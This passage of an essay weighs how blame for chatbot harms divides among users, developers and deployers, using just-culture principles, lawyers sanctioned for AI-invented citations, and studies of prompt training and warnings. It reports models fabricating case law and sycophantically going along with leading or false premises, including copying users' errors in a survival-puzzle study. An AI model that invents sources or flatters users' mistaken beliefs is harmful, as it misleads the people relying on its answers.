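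Who investigates also matters. *Don't Blame the User* observes that people who watch someone make a use error in a test tend to blame that person, especially when the observers have a personal or financial stake in the device. Employees reviewing a complaint about their own company's chatbot have such a stake. Jurors don't, but they may blame users for other reasons, which researchers can study with mock trials.

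### Just culture and the substitution test

If every error has a cause further up the system, it can seem that nobody is ever careless. *In place of fear*, an article from MiP, a British union for health service managers, reports the worry that a no-blame policy could let staff evade responsibility for deliberate wrongdoing. With chatbots, ordinary carelessness is also a concern. A user who knows that someone else will always pay for the harm has less reason to spend a minute describing the problem properly. More careful users may then face higher prices or a chatbot that refuses more questions.

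Reason never proposed abolishing blame. He accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious and wants organisations to develop a "just culture", in which people share an understanding of where blameless actions end and blameworthy ones begin. Without it, he argues, people won't trust the organisation enough to report their errors. A common version, associated with the safety consultant David Marx, sorts behaviour by what the person knew:

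- Honest error is unintended, and the person needs support and a better system.
- At-risk behaviour is a choice whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly thinks justified. It calls for coaching and for removing whatever rewards the shortcut.
- Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious and unjustified risk, and it deserves a penalty.

Sidney Dekker, who has written widely on accident investigation, adds that it matters who draws the line. If a developer draws it, and its terms of use make users responsible for checking every answer, nearly every injured user will be considered at fault.

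To decide which category applies, investigators often use a substitution test. They imagine someone with similar experience and qualifications in the same circumstances. If that person would have acted the same way, the cause probably lies in wider problems. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, Britain's regulator for those professions, recommends the test in *Promote a just culture*.

Common behaviour can still be careless, as when many drivers glance at their phones, so the test should be combined with other questions. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) has investigators check whether an agreed protocol or accepted practice covered the action and whether that protocol or practice was workable. An earlier NHS guide, reproduced in EPUT's *A just culture guide*, also has them check whether the person knowingly departed from the protocol and whether there were signs of physical or mental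 illness. It requires them to judge each action separately, which is useful for chatbots because someone may write a blameless prompt and then rely on the answer carelessly.

### A hurried patient, a user seeking confirmation and a hospital doctor

In the first case, the man with the tight chest, typing in a hurry between two meetings, made an honest error when he left out the stairs. The transcripts suggest that many people like him would have done the same, and no protocol tells patients how to describe a symptom to a chatbot. His reading of the answer needs a separate judgement. If the first line had told him that tightness brought on by effort needs a doctor that day, most people in his place would have noticed, and ignoring it would be at-risk behaviour or worse. If the same advice had appeared in the ninth paragraph, most hurried people would have missed it, and the layout would need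 fixing.

A woman who wants to stop taking her blood pressure tablets might ask a chatbot, "My blood pressure has been fine for months, so I can stop the tablets, right?" She hopes for a yes, but people often ask friends and doctors questions this way, and she may not know that the phrasing can affect a chatbot's answer. Her error is an honest one. The case is different if her doctor has told her that the tablets are the reason her blood pressure is fine, the chatbot tells her the same, and she tries to get around this good advice by starting new conversations until an answer agrees with her.

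This is at least at-risk behaviour, and it becomes reckless if she understands the danger of a stroke and goes ahead anyway. Fear and illness can weaken the case for calling a user reckless. Joe Riley, who refused leukaemia treatment after consulting a chatbot, also went against doctors' opinions, but he was elderly and seriously ill. The FDA's guidance lists a user's medical condition and emotional state among the factors designers should consider, and a company that offers health advice should expect many of its users to be sick or frightened. Even if the woman is reckless, her conduct doesn't excuse a model that eventually agrees with her.

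The hospital doctor who left out the kidney test is judged against other doctors of similar training, which is a stricter standard. Doctors know that poor kidney function can change the right dose, so this one can't plead ignorance as the man can. If the rule was workable, colleagues followed it and the doctor knowingly skipped it, the doctor is at least partly at fault. Leaving out the test would be reckless if the doctor also knew that this patient's kidneys were failing.

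The verdict changes if the test result takes ten minutes to find and everyone on the ward skips looking it up. Disciplining one doctor would then leave the other patients on the ward in the same danger. The FDA's examples of safe design include automating steps that people tend to get wrong, and a hospital could have its system add the test result to each dosing question. Although we can expect more of a user with professional training, that training does not reduce what we can expect of the deployer.

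### Where the comparison with hospitals and aviation weakens

Hospitals and airlines choose and train their staff, and can retrain them after an error, whereas almost anyone can use a consumer chatbot. This makes the system approach more compelling for chatbots, since the company can change its product far more easily than it can change millions of users. It also makes the substitution test less precise. A nurse's peers are easy to identify, but the "similar person" for a chatbot user might be a retired engineer or a frightened teenager, and the result depends on which one the investigator picks.

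Nobody supervises the user at home. In a hospital, a colleague may notice a risky shortcut and a manager can coach the person who takes it. For a chatbot user, only the product can do the coaching, perhaps by pointing out that the user has asked the same question four times. Discipline has no obvious counterpart. An employer can decide not to punish a nurse for an honest error, and the patient's claim for compensation is a separate matter. With a chatbot, the person who made the error is often also the person who was hurt, and calling the user blameless does nothing about their medical bills.

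Reporting is probably the largest gap. Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, notes that aircraft accidents are rare and highly visible, and that they lead to exhaustive investigations and public reports. A bad answer from a chatbot is usually private. A user who never learns that it was wrong can't report it, and one who recovers has little reason to. Companies have a written record of the conversation, which hospitals mostly lack, and could search it for recurring omissions if their privacy rules allow it. However, the record ends when the user closes the app, so it may show that a man asked about stress and received a reassuring answer, but not that he had a heart attack two days later.

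## What users can reasonably be asked to do

The man with the tight chest may have made an honest error in leaving out the stairs, but he was the only one who knew about them. If we ask nothing of users, we have no way to get facts that only they know.

### The case for holding users responsible

The user is also the only one who knows what the answer is for. A tenant with a damp flat might type, "Write the strongest case that my landlord has to pay for the repairs." This leading prompt is fine if the tenant wants a letter to send, and a balanced account would be useless. But if the tenant is deciding whether to stop paying rent, the same one-sided text is dangerous because it leaves out the landlord's best arguments. The model can't tell which situation it is in because the prompt is identical. Debaters, speechwriters and defence lawyers routinely need one-sided text, and a developer that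 trained its model to resist such requests would make it less useful to them.

The user also decides what to do with the answer. If a tenant uses a model to draft a letter to a landlord, the letter has no effect until the tenant sends it, and the tenant can check it against the lease first.

*Beyond the prompt* (Benhammou, 2025) makes a narrower case for user accountability. It starts from three ways handing a task to a machine can weaken accountability: many people share the responsibility, an organisation pushes someone to use the system, or the user accepts its output without understanding how it works. Benhammou argues that individual users can control only the last. This modest claim is hard to reject, since most adults can learn that chatbots make things up, but users can know this in general and still be unable to identify which sentences are made up.

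### Five principles for prompting

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, develop the user's side of the bargain into practical advice. They distinguish two ways of using a model. In "knowledge generation", the user asks a question and treats the answer as coming from an authority. In "knowledge injection", the user supplies the evidence or has the system retrieve it, and the model organises it, so that readers can see what the answer rests on. They prefer the second and propose five principles:

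- Epistemic humility: write questions that allow for the possibility that you are wrong.
- Explicit uncertainty: ask the model to separate established findings from speculation and to point out where the evidence fits several conclusions.
- Source sensitivity: ask for references and check them against the originals.
- No deceptive framing: don't use an instruction such as "act as a cardiologist" to give an answer authority it lacks.
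- Suitable tasks: use models to summarise, draft and explore, and leave the final checking and serious decisions to people.

In Germani and Spitale's main example, a user prompts a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment or policy works, asks for references, and presents the result as an objective review of the evidence. They fault the developer for building a model that goes along with the conclusion and may invent references, the institution for using the text in its work without anyone verifying it, and the user for framing the task deceptively and ignoring contrary evidence. Societies, the fourth party in their scheme, set the laws and norms for acceptable use. Germani and Spitale insist that sharing responsibility doesn't dilute it and that the shares need not be equal, but they offer no method for working them out.

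Most of what the user did wrong in this example came after the prompt. If the user had given the same text the heading "The case for this treatment", readers would have known that it argued for one side. Germani and Spitale go further and call it "epistemic deception" to present an answer that confirms one's beliefs as objective analysis, even without intent to deceive. That seems too harsh for a user who sincerely believes the answer, because a just culture would usually treat passing on the mistake as an honest error.

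### Seeing the bias in your own question

The principles work best when the bias is visible in the wording. Users can spot "demonstrate", "confirm" or "right?" without knowing any medicine. Germani and Spitale rewrite a request for the evidence that "climate lockdowns" are necessary and inevitable. They ask instead for the range of views on climate-related mobility restrictions, with a clear distinction between what is based on evidence and what is based on political or ethical assumptions.

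A false premise, such as the belief that heart trouble never starts before 60, is much harder to spot, because the person who holds it takes it for a fact. Few people would see a problem with "I've settled on Luna" either, though it shifted the answers in Parikh's experiment. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes the same problem for people who go to court without a lawyer. They often describe their claims in everyday language or rely on popular misconceptions, and the main risk the paper identifies is that a model will build its answer on the mistaken premise. This is a prediction about legal questions, not a measurement, but it fits what Sathyanathan and colleagues found when they put false claims to models.

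Germani and Spitale's partial reply is that someone who knows nothing about a subject can still ask for the strongest competing arguments, for primary sources, and for the points on which experts disagree. The man could have added, without knowing any cardiology, "What would you need to know to rule out something serious?" But he would have had to suspect that the question was worth asking, and then judge whether the answer was any good.

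Germani and Spitale concede that people with little experience of AI or of searching for information may not notice a wrong citation or missing evidence. When users lack knowledge, they write, more of the burden shifts to source transparency, verification and the design of the system. So although their account starts from the user's duties, those duties are smaller for the people most likely to write a misleading prompt by accident.

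### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers are a useful contrast because their job includes writing one-sided text, and they have the training and the duty to check it.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. A passenger had sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers had to answer the objection that he had sued too late. They used ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Their request signalled the conclusion they wanted and presupposed that cases supported it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions on AI-invented material, lists at least six cited cases that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered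 them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

In its sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, the court found nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. A lawyer who reads every case before filing has met that duty even if the prompt was leading, and a neutral prompt does not excuse filing an invented answer. Courts can also enforce this rule more easily than one about good prompting, because they have the filing but seldom see the prompt.

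Lawyers can't rely on a model to tell them that no supporting case exists. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) took passages from American court opinions, removed the description of what a cited case had decided, and had models pick the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, every description was wrong, and the models could choose "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong description in 38–86% of those items. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

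### What the number of cases shows about deterrence

Demir reports that by October 2026 Charlotin's database listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of these matters, someone had cited a real source for a claim it did not support. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

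The penalties vary widely. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, though some of these sums are awards of legal fees. Vaquill also found several orders in which the lawyer's honesty after the problem was discovered affected the penalty.

Many people had expected the early cases to frighten lawyers off. The software developer Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity around the first one would "inoculate" the profession. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. The number of cases has certainly gone up, but it is the product of three things:

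recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation that nobody removed × share of those that a court notices and discusses

Nobody knows how much lawyers use AI. The count for American lawyers rose about 15-fold between 2024 and 2025. If their use of AI had grown 30-fold, an invented figure, while fear of sanctions halved the share of careless filings, the count would still have risen 15-fold. Courts and opponents have probably also become better at spotting fakes, which would raise the count too.

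We therefore can't tell from the count whether sanctions deter individual lawyers, though it suggests that sanctions and publicity have not outweighed the growth in use and detection. To measure deterrence, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a court imposed a heavy penalty, and compare the change with that in similar courts.

Changes in the models also affect the count. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of citations that did not exist or carried the wrong case name fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that last rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least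 one bad one, if the errors are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ ≈ 0.74

GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, so the rate may have changed again.

### Whether lawyers should see it coming

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that when language models invent legal cases, this is a foreseeable result of how the models work. If so, a lawyer can't treat an invented case as a freak accident, and professional competence includes knowing about the risk.

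They support this with a toy model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when it chooses what comes next. Each type of content gets a pair of coordinates, and the toy model produces whichever type scores highest against a weighted average of the text so far. In an example based on *Mata*, correct legal analysis has the coordinates (0.8, 0) and falsehood has (0.9, 0.5). After six steps of correct analysis, the average is (0.5898, −0.1072), which gives these scores:

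correct analysis: 0.8 × 0.5898 + 0 × (−0.1072) ≈ 0.472

falsehood: 0.9 × 0.5898 + 0.5 × (−0.1072) ≈ 0.477

False output now scores higher, so the toy model starts producing made-up cases right after a run of good work. A lawyer who checked the opening paragraphs and then relaxed would miss them.

The advice to check everything is sound, but its derivation is weak. The toy model's switch to falsehood depends on the coordinates that Restrepo and colleagues chose. If falsehood had the coordinates (0.7, 0.5), the model would never switch in this example. They also blame the unsettled legal question in the prompt for destabilising the model, but in their arithmetic the question delays the switch. Without the two entries that represent it, the switch comes after four correct steps instead of six.

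Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a deliberate simplification and that courts can sanction lawyers without it. Two thousand recorded incidents make the risk that AI will invent cases foreseeable enough. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, Judge Elrod wrote in the Fifth Circuit's February decision that lawyers can certainly no longer plead ignorance of this risk. Developers should expect it too, since they can measure how often their models invent cases.

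### The blogger who repeats a false accusation

Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, a 2026 comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, considers an elderly blogger with no professional training who uses AI, perhaps unknowingly, to gather news on a niche topic. The AI invents something scandalous about a person, the blogger posts it, the post goes viral, and the blogger faces defamation lawsuits.

Pearson proposes a "negligence shield" that would make users liable for recklessness or worse, but not for carelessness. Users would lose the shield if they had expertise in AI, if the same model had already caused similar harm under their supervision, or if they had deliberately used a model plainly designed to be dangerous. For accidents that the shield covers, liability would shift to the company that developed the model or brought it to market.

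The best argument for shielding careless users from liability is that ordinary users can't tell which requests are risky. If they were liable for carelessness, they might avoid many harmless uses. A company can see patterns across all its users and block dangerous uses more precisely. Pearson also points to *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a judge declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed cases invented by Google's Bard chatbot. The judge found that the lawyer had been negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but had acted in good faith. The decision gives the proposal only limited support because sanctions punish misconduct. A judge can decline to sanction a careless lawyer without deciding that a person harmed by carelessness should go without compensation.

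The shield would also change defamation law considerably. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation usually has to prove at least negligence, while a politician or celebrity has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Under Pearson's proposal, private people suing the blogger would have to meet something close to the harder test whenever the falsehood came from an AI. A blogger who copied a rumour from a chatbot would have more protection than one who copied it from a stranger's email, even if either could have found out it was false with one phone call.

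Pearson suggests that companies could require users to complete a tutorial on the model's shortcomings, after which those users would know enough to lose their protection from liability for carelessness. But if a few screens at sign-up are enough, every company will add them, and the blogger will be liable again.

### What raises a user's duty

We can reasonably ask more of users who have expertise in the subject or in AI. Someone who knows the subject can supply the relevant facts and recognise a strange answer, so we can expect a better prompt from a cardiologist than from a patient with a tight chest. Someone who knows AI but not the subject may not write a better prompt, but knows that a fluent answer needs checking.

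How much checking we can reasonably ask of users depends on how hard it is. A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database can usually find out in a minute whether a case exists. A person without a lawyer often has no subscription, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Free databases have gaps. In their test, CourtListener, a large free database, returned no result for 132 genuine citations. Canada has a free database that covers all its courts, and one tribunal there described the check as "a simple search". A litigant without a lawyer can therefore check a citation much more easily in Toronto than in Texas.

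Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes longer than checking whether the case exists, because someone has to read it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing were false. The lawyer corrected the filing by removing the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

Users can be asked to take more care when they can see that the stakes are high. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Any lawyer knows what is at stake for the client in such an appeal. But the man with the tight chest thought he was asking about stress and didn't know how serious his question was.

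Users' intent matters less when they write a prompt than when they use the output. A tenant may ask for a one-sided letter and send it as one, but it would be wrong to show the same text to a worried neighbour as a neutral summary of the law.

Even amateurs have a greater duty to check an AI's answer when a mistake could harm someone else. Adults may take some risks with their own money or health that they may not take with another person's. A lawyer who takes a shortcut can lose the client's case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions over false AI citations. When a hobby blogger repeats an accusation from an AI, the person accused had no chance to word the prompt, read a warning or check the answer. We can't hold the blogger to a lawyer's standard, but we can ask for a second source before the blogger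 repeats an accusation against a named person.

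## Testing whether training people to prompt improves results

Asking users to write careful prompts is reasonable only if they can learn how. If a short lesson works, someone who took it and ignored it bears more responsibility, and the company that offered it has prevented some harm. If people forget the lesson within days, or write more careful prompts but still believe wrong answers, it protects hardly anyone. Researchers have begun to test whether such lessons work, mostly in small experiments with older models.

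### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares people who had the training with similar people who didn't, and gives both groups the same chatbot. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* describes a trial in which one group of doctors spent five minutes learning to use ChatGPT and then answered questions with it. The other group learned to search the medical literature and used ordinary internet searches, so any difference could come from the tool instead of the lesson. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that physicians with GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 43%. But all 58 had taken the same 20-hour course in using AI, so the gap doesn't measure the course's effect.

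In *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) had secondary school pupils write prompts for three school tasks, with automatic feedback on each attempt. By the third task, more pupils explained the background to their question, and pupils' confidence had risen by about 10%. No other group did the tasks without feedback, so most of the improvement may have come from practice.

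Confidence is a poor measure of prompting ability. *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education* compares students who had completed a set of AI activities with students who had not started them, and finds a large difference in self-rated prompting ability. However, the higher-scoring group was also two semesters further into the degree.

A test should also measure the user's final decision, because people can write a good prompt and still misread the answer. Many of Bean and colleagues' participants misread the answers they received. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) followed 36 graduate students through a data science course. The students wrote better prompts after a live demonstration and more time on the tasks, but Ma and colleagues concluded that learning to check the output probably takes guided practice and feedback.

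Finally, some time should pass between the training and the test, because a man with a tight chest won't have had a lesson on prompting five minutes before he types his question.

### A one-sentence reminder about health questions

Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, tested training that was only one sentence long. They asked 300 British adults to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening from a chatbot, using up to four prompts. A random half saw a sentence telling them to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. Raters who did not know who had seen the sentence then scored the chatbot's answers on two scales, one for the general quality of health information and one for the information a person needs to make a decision.

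Without the reminder, the answers reached only about 17% of the maximum on the general scale and 13% on the decision scale. The reminder raised both scores, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) of 0.05 and 0.04. Partial eta squared is a share of variation:

variation due to the reminder / (variation due to the reminder + unexplained variation)

The reminder explains 4–5% of the differences in quality that remain after controlling for which chatbot people used. For two equal groups, the 5% figure corresponds to a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the reminder would have the better answer about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. That is a decent effect for a one-sentence reminder, which lengthened the average prompt from 7.3 words to 8.2, but the answers still fell far short of the standard.

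Rebitschek and colleagues also wrote prompts themselves, at three levels of knowledge. On the benefits of screening, for example, the least informed prompt asked about the advantage, and the most informed one asked for the absolute effect, meaning how many people out of a given number benefit. The effect sizes were 0.19 and, on the decision scale, 0.75. The larger figure is partly a result of the scale's design, because the scale gives points for much the same facts that the informed prompts requested. Even so, knowing what to ask for mattered far more than the reminder did, and one sentence can't teach that. But even with the best-informed prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini scored below 50% of the maximum.

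The three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, had modest abilities even by 2024 standards, so current models would probably score higher without any prompt training. The task also lowered the scores, because participants were looking into screening in general, but 18 of the 27 points on the decision scale depended on information about a particular test, such as mammography. This affected both groups, so the comparison between them is still valid. A larger limitation is that the researchers measured the answers, not whether participants understood their options any better.

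### Tips against sycophancy

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, did examine the decisions users reached. They gave 60 people with little chatbot experience survival puzzles, which involve ranking objects by how useful they would be in an emergency. For each puzzle, participants ranked the objects alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Participants did two puzzles before the training and two after.

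All 60 participants watched a video about language models and sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them five general tips on writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 got five tips against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The experiment therefore tests whether the specialised tips work better than general ones, but it can't show how either group would have compared with people who had no training.

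Some of the users' mistakes carried over into the model's advice. A user's first list contained 2.21 wrong objects on average, and for every four additional wrong objects in that list, the model's list contained about one additional wrong object. Koyuturk and colleagues call the share of a user's wrong objects that the model repeats "error carryover". Other things being equal, when the advice repeated all of the user's errors, it scored about 0.39 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 than when it repeated none, and the user's final ranking scored about 0.09 lower.

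The tips against sycophancy did not measurably reduce error carryover. The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect, however. From the published figures, the 95% interval for the change in the odds is

e^(0.152 ± 1.96 × 0.411) ≈ 0.52 to 2.60

which covers everything from roughly halving the odds to more than doubling them.

After the specialised tips, one narrower kind of copying did fall: the model was less likely to put a user's wrong object in the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the model would otherwise have copied 40% of the wrong objects into the same position (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 0.26 would reduce that to about 15%, with the interval running from about 6% to 33%.

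This improvement may be worth little, because the final rankings were no more accurate with the specialised tips than with the general ones. Suppose a user planning to survive on the moon ranks a box of matches third, and the model moves it to fifth. The copying score improves, but the matches are still ranked too high, because they don't burn on the moon. Before the training, the model also followed the order of the wrong objects more closely in the group that later got the specialised tips, so part of the fall in copying may be a return to normal.

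The tip about assumptions might have led the man with the tight chest to leave "Could this be stress?" out of his message, but it would not have led him to mention the stairs.

### A two-hour workshop for pupils

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a longer and more practical kind of training. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school learned why chatbots give incomplete or wrong answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that the pupils could use or replace, and three of the six prompts left out important information.

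Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the underspecified prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who did not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their final answers scored an average of 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29 for the other group. A randomly chosen workshop pupil would beat a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 62% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

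The follow-up questions are the most encouraging result, because each one is another chance for a missing fact to come up. In the workshop group, pupils who asked them also scored about 5 points out of 20 higher on their answers, but asking brought no such benefit in the other group. Perhaps the workshop pupils asked better questions, but we can't check because the researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy.

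Rewriting a prompt can also do harm. When untrained pupils replaced a suggested prompt that was already good, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they kept it. The workshop pupils' scores did not fall when they rewrote such prompts. A company that tells its users to reword every question, without showing them which information to keep, could therefore make some answers worse.

The two groups may have differed from the start. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and nobody had measured the pupils' ability in science beforehand. The results cover 116 of the 162 pupils who began. Of the rest, 19 did not finish the exercises, and 27, about a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. If keener pupils were more likely to turn up at the end of the school year, the results overstate the workshop's benefit. The other group had only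 one session to attend, so its pupils could not drop out in the same way. Such differences could easily account for a gap of one point in 20, but less easily for the gap in follow-up questions.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Pupils who accept fewer bad prompts may have learned to notice missing facts, or they may have become suspicious of everything. To find out which, researchers have to count the good prompts that pupils reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

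*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19. About half, chosen at random, spent around four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to prompt it. The rest read only a short introduction. All of them then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were wrong.

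| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues: accepted an underspecified prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Clerc and colleagues: rejected a well-specified prompt | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Puppart and Aru: accepted a wrong answer | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Puppart and Aru: rejected a correct answer | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Averaged across the two kinds of error, poor decisions fell from about 44% to 39% with the French workshop and rose from about 38% to 43% with the Estonian text. Both changes could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two groups told good prompts from bad ones, and 36 pupils are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Trained Estonian pupils rejected nearly twice as many correct answers, a statistically significant difference, while their improvement on the other kind of error was not significant. They nevertheless rated themselves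 better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely than the other group did.

The results may differ because the French pupils practised and could question the chatbot, while the Estonian pupils only read a text and looked at screenshots. However, Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. Warnings attached to the answer itself are a different measure and need separate tests.

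A larger trial raises the same doubt about whether training improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults either to watch a video on the history of AI or to play the part of a language model being trained. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to give to charity, hand over money for no stated cause or choose a promoted hotel. The role-players had 42% lower odds of giving in. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the role-players would have. But the role-players were also less likely to give to the charity, Save the Children, which is a legitimate cause. Those who did pay showed some sign of judgement, because they gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause than payers in the video group did.

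Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested whether explaining which health questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT changes what people intend to ask. They randomly showed Australian adults without a university education an animation explaining this, a set of images explaining it, or neither, and analysed 592 responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's intention to ask the riskier questions averaged 3.12 with no material, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Their intention to ask safer questions did not change.

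One of the riskier questions was whether to see a doctor about symptoms, which is close to what the man with the tight chest needed to know. If he had seen the animation, he might not have asked a chatbot, but that would help him only if he rang a doctor instead of ignoring the tightness. People also don't always do what they say they will, as Ayre and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training people who know the subject

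The most favourable result comes from *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026), in which 164 law students took an exam that required them to spot legal issues. Some had no language model, some could use one, and some could use one after about ten minutes of training. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points (roughly a third of a letter grade) higher than those who had the model without training. Students who had the model without training did no better than those who had no model.

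Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model (41% compared with 26%), but that can hardly explain the whole gain of 0.27 grade points. If it did, the additional 15% of students would have gained an average of 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points each, or nearly two letter grades. Some of the gain probably came from students who would have used the model anyway, or from luck, and Chen and Bao report wide margins of error. Any part of the gain that did come from wider use isn't evidence that trained users cope better with misleading prompts. Wider use would mean more bad answers if the model often went along with such prompts.

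Experts can still follow bad advice after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered prompting and the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This half scored 14 percentage points lower than the other, after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot. The trial had no untrained group, so scores might have been even lower without the course.

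### Who benefits, and for how long

Training seems to work best for habits that need no knowledge of the subject, such as asking about risks or sending a second message. It seems to help less when people must recognise a missing fact or a wrong answer. In Ma and colleagues' course, students with more technical experience did better when they had plenty of time, and familiarity with language models made no clear difference. Among Rebitschek and colleagues' untrained participants, those with more education and more general experience of chatbots got better answers, but those who often asked chatbots about health got worse ones. These are correlations, and the frequent askers may differ in other ways, but they suggest that people don't learn to ask good health questions through practice alone.

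How long the benefits last is unknown. In these comparisons with untrained people, the longest reported delay before a test of behaviour is two days. Ma and colleagues followed their students for a semester, but all the students saw the demonstration. The asthma trial's follow-up with doctors after two weeks used a questionnaire rather than a test of behaviour. A better trial would randomly assign several hundred adults, use a current model, and test them again after three months on their own questions.

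Such a trial should also count the people who skip the lesson. Puppart and Aru excluded five of their 42 volunteers for reading the text in under 30 seconds, which makes sense in an experiment about the text. Outside the experiment, those five would still be users, and a page of tips would not have helped them.

Lessons can go out of date even when people remember them. Someone who learned in 2024 to avoid ending prompts with "right?" may now be guarding against the wrong thing, since many newer models in Parikh's test resisted that wording. Newer models may also ask for missing facts more often, which would leave less for user training to fix.

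The man with the tight chest should be held only slightly more responsible if he once read a page of prompting tips, because there is little evidence that the tips would have changed what he did. We can expect more of a hospital doctor who practised on realistic cases earlier the same week, though the Pakistani trial is a reason not to expect too much.

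## Testing whether warnings change how far people rely on answers

A page of prompting tips helps only people who read it beforehand, whereas users can see a warning while they read the answer. Warnings are also easy to add, which is why ChatGPT has carried the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." If warnings like this work, a user who ignores one is more at fault for relying on a bad answer.

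That line will help the man with the tight chest only if he notices it, understands what kind of mistake it means, believes it could apply to his own question, remembers it when deciding whether to ring a doctor, and then rings one. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarises research on product warnings by Wogalter and Laughery that describes a similar chain, in which people must notice a warning, understand it and respond to it. Position, formatting and signal words affect whether people notice a warning. Even people who have read it may discount it if the text around it seems useful or authoritative, as a fluent answer about stress does.

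Some people drop out at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of those who reach each of the five steps complete it. Then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, act on the warning. Printing the warning so large that nobody can miss it raises only the first step to 100%, which brings the total to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### Warnings that appear on every answer

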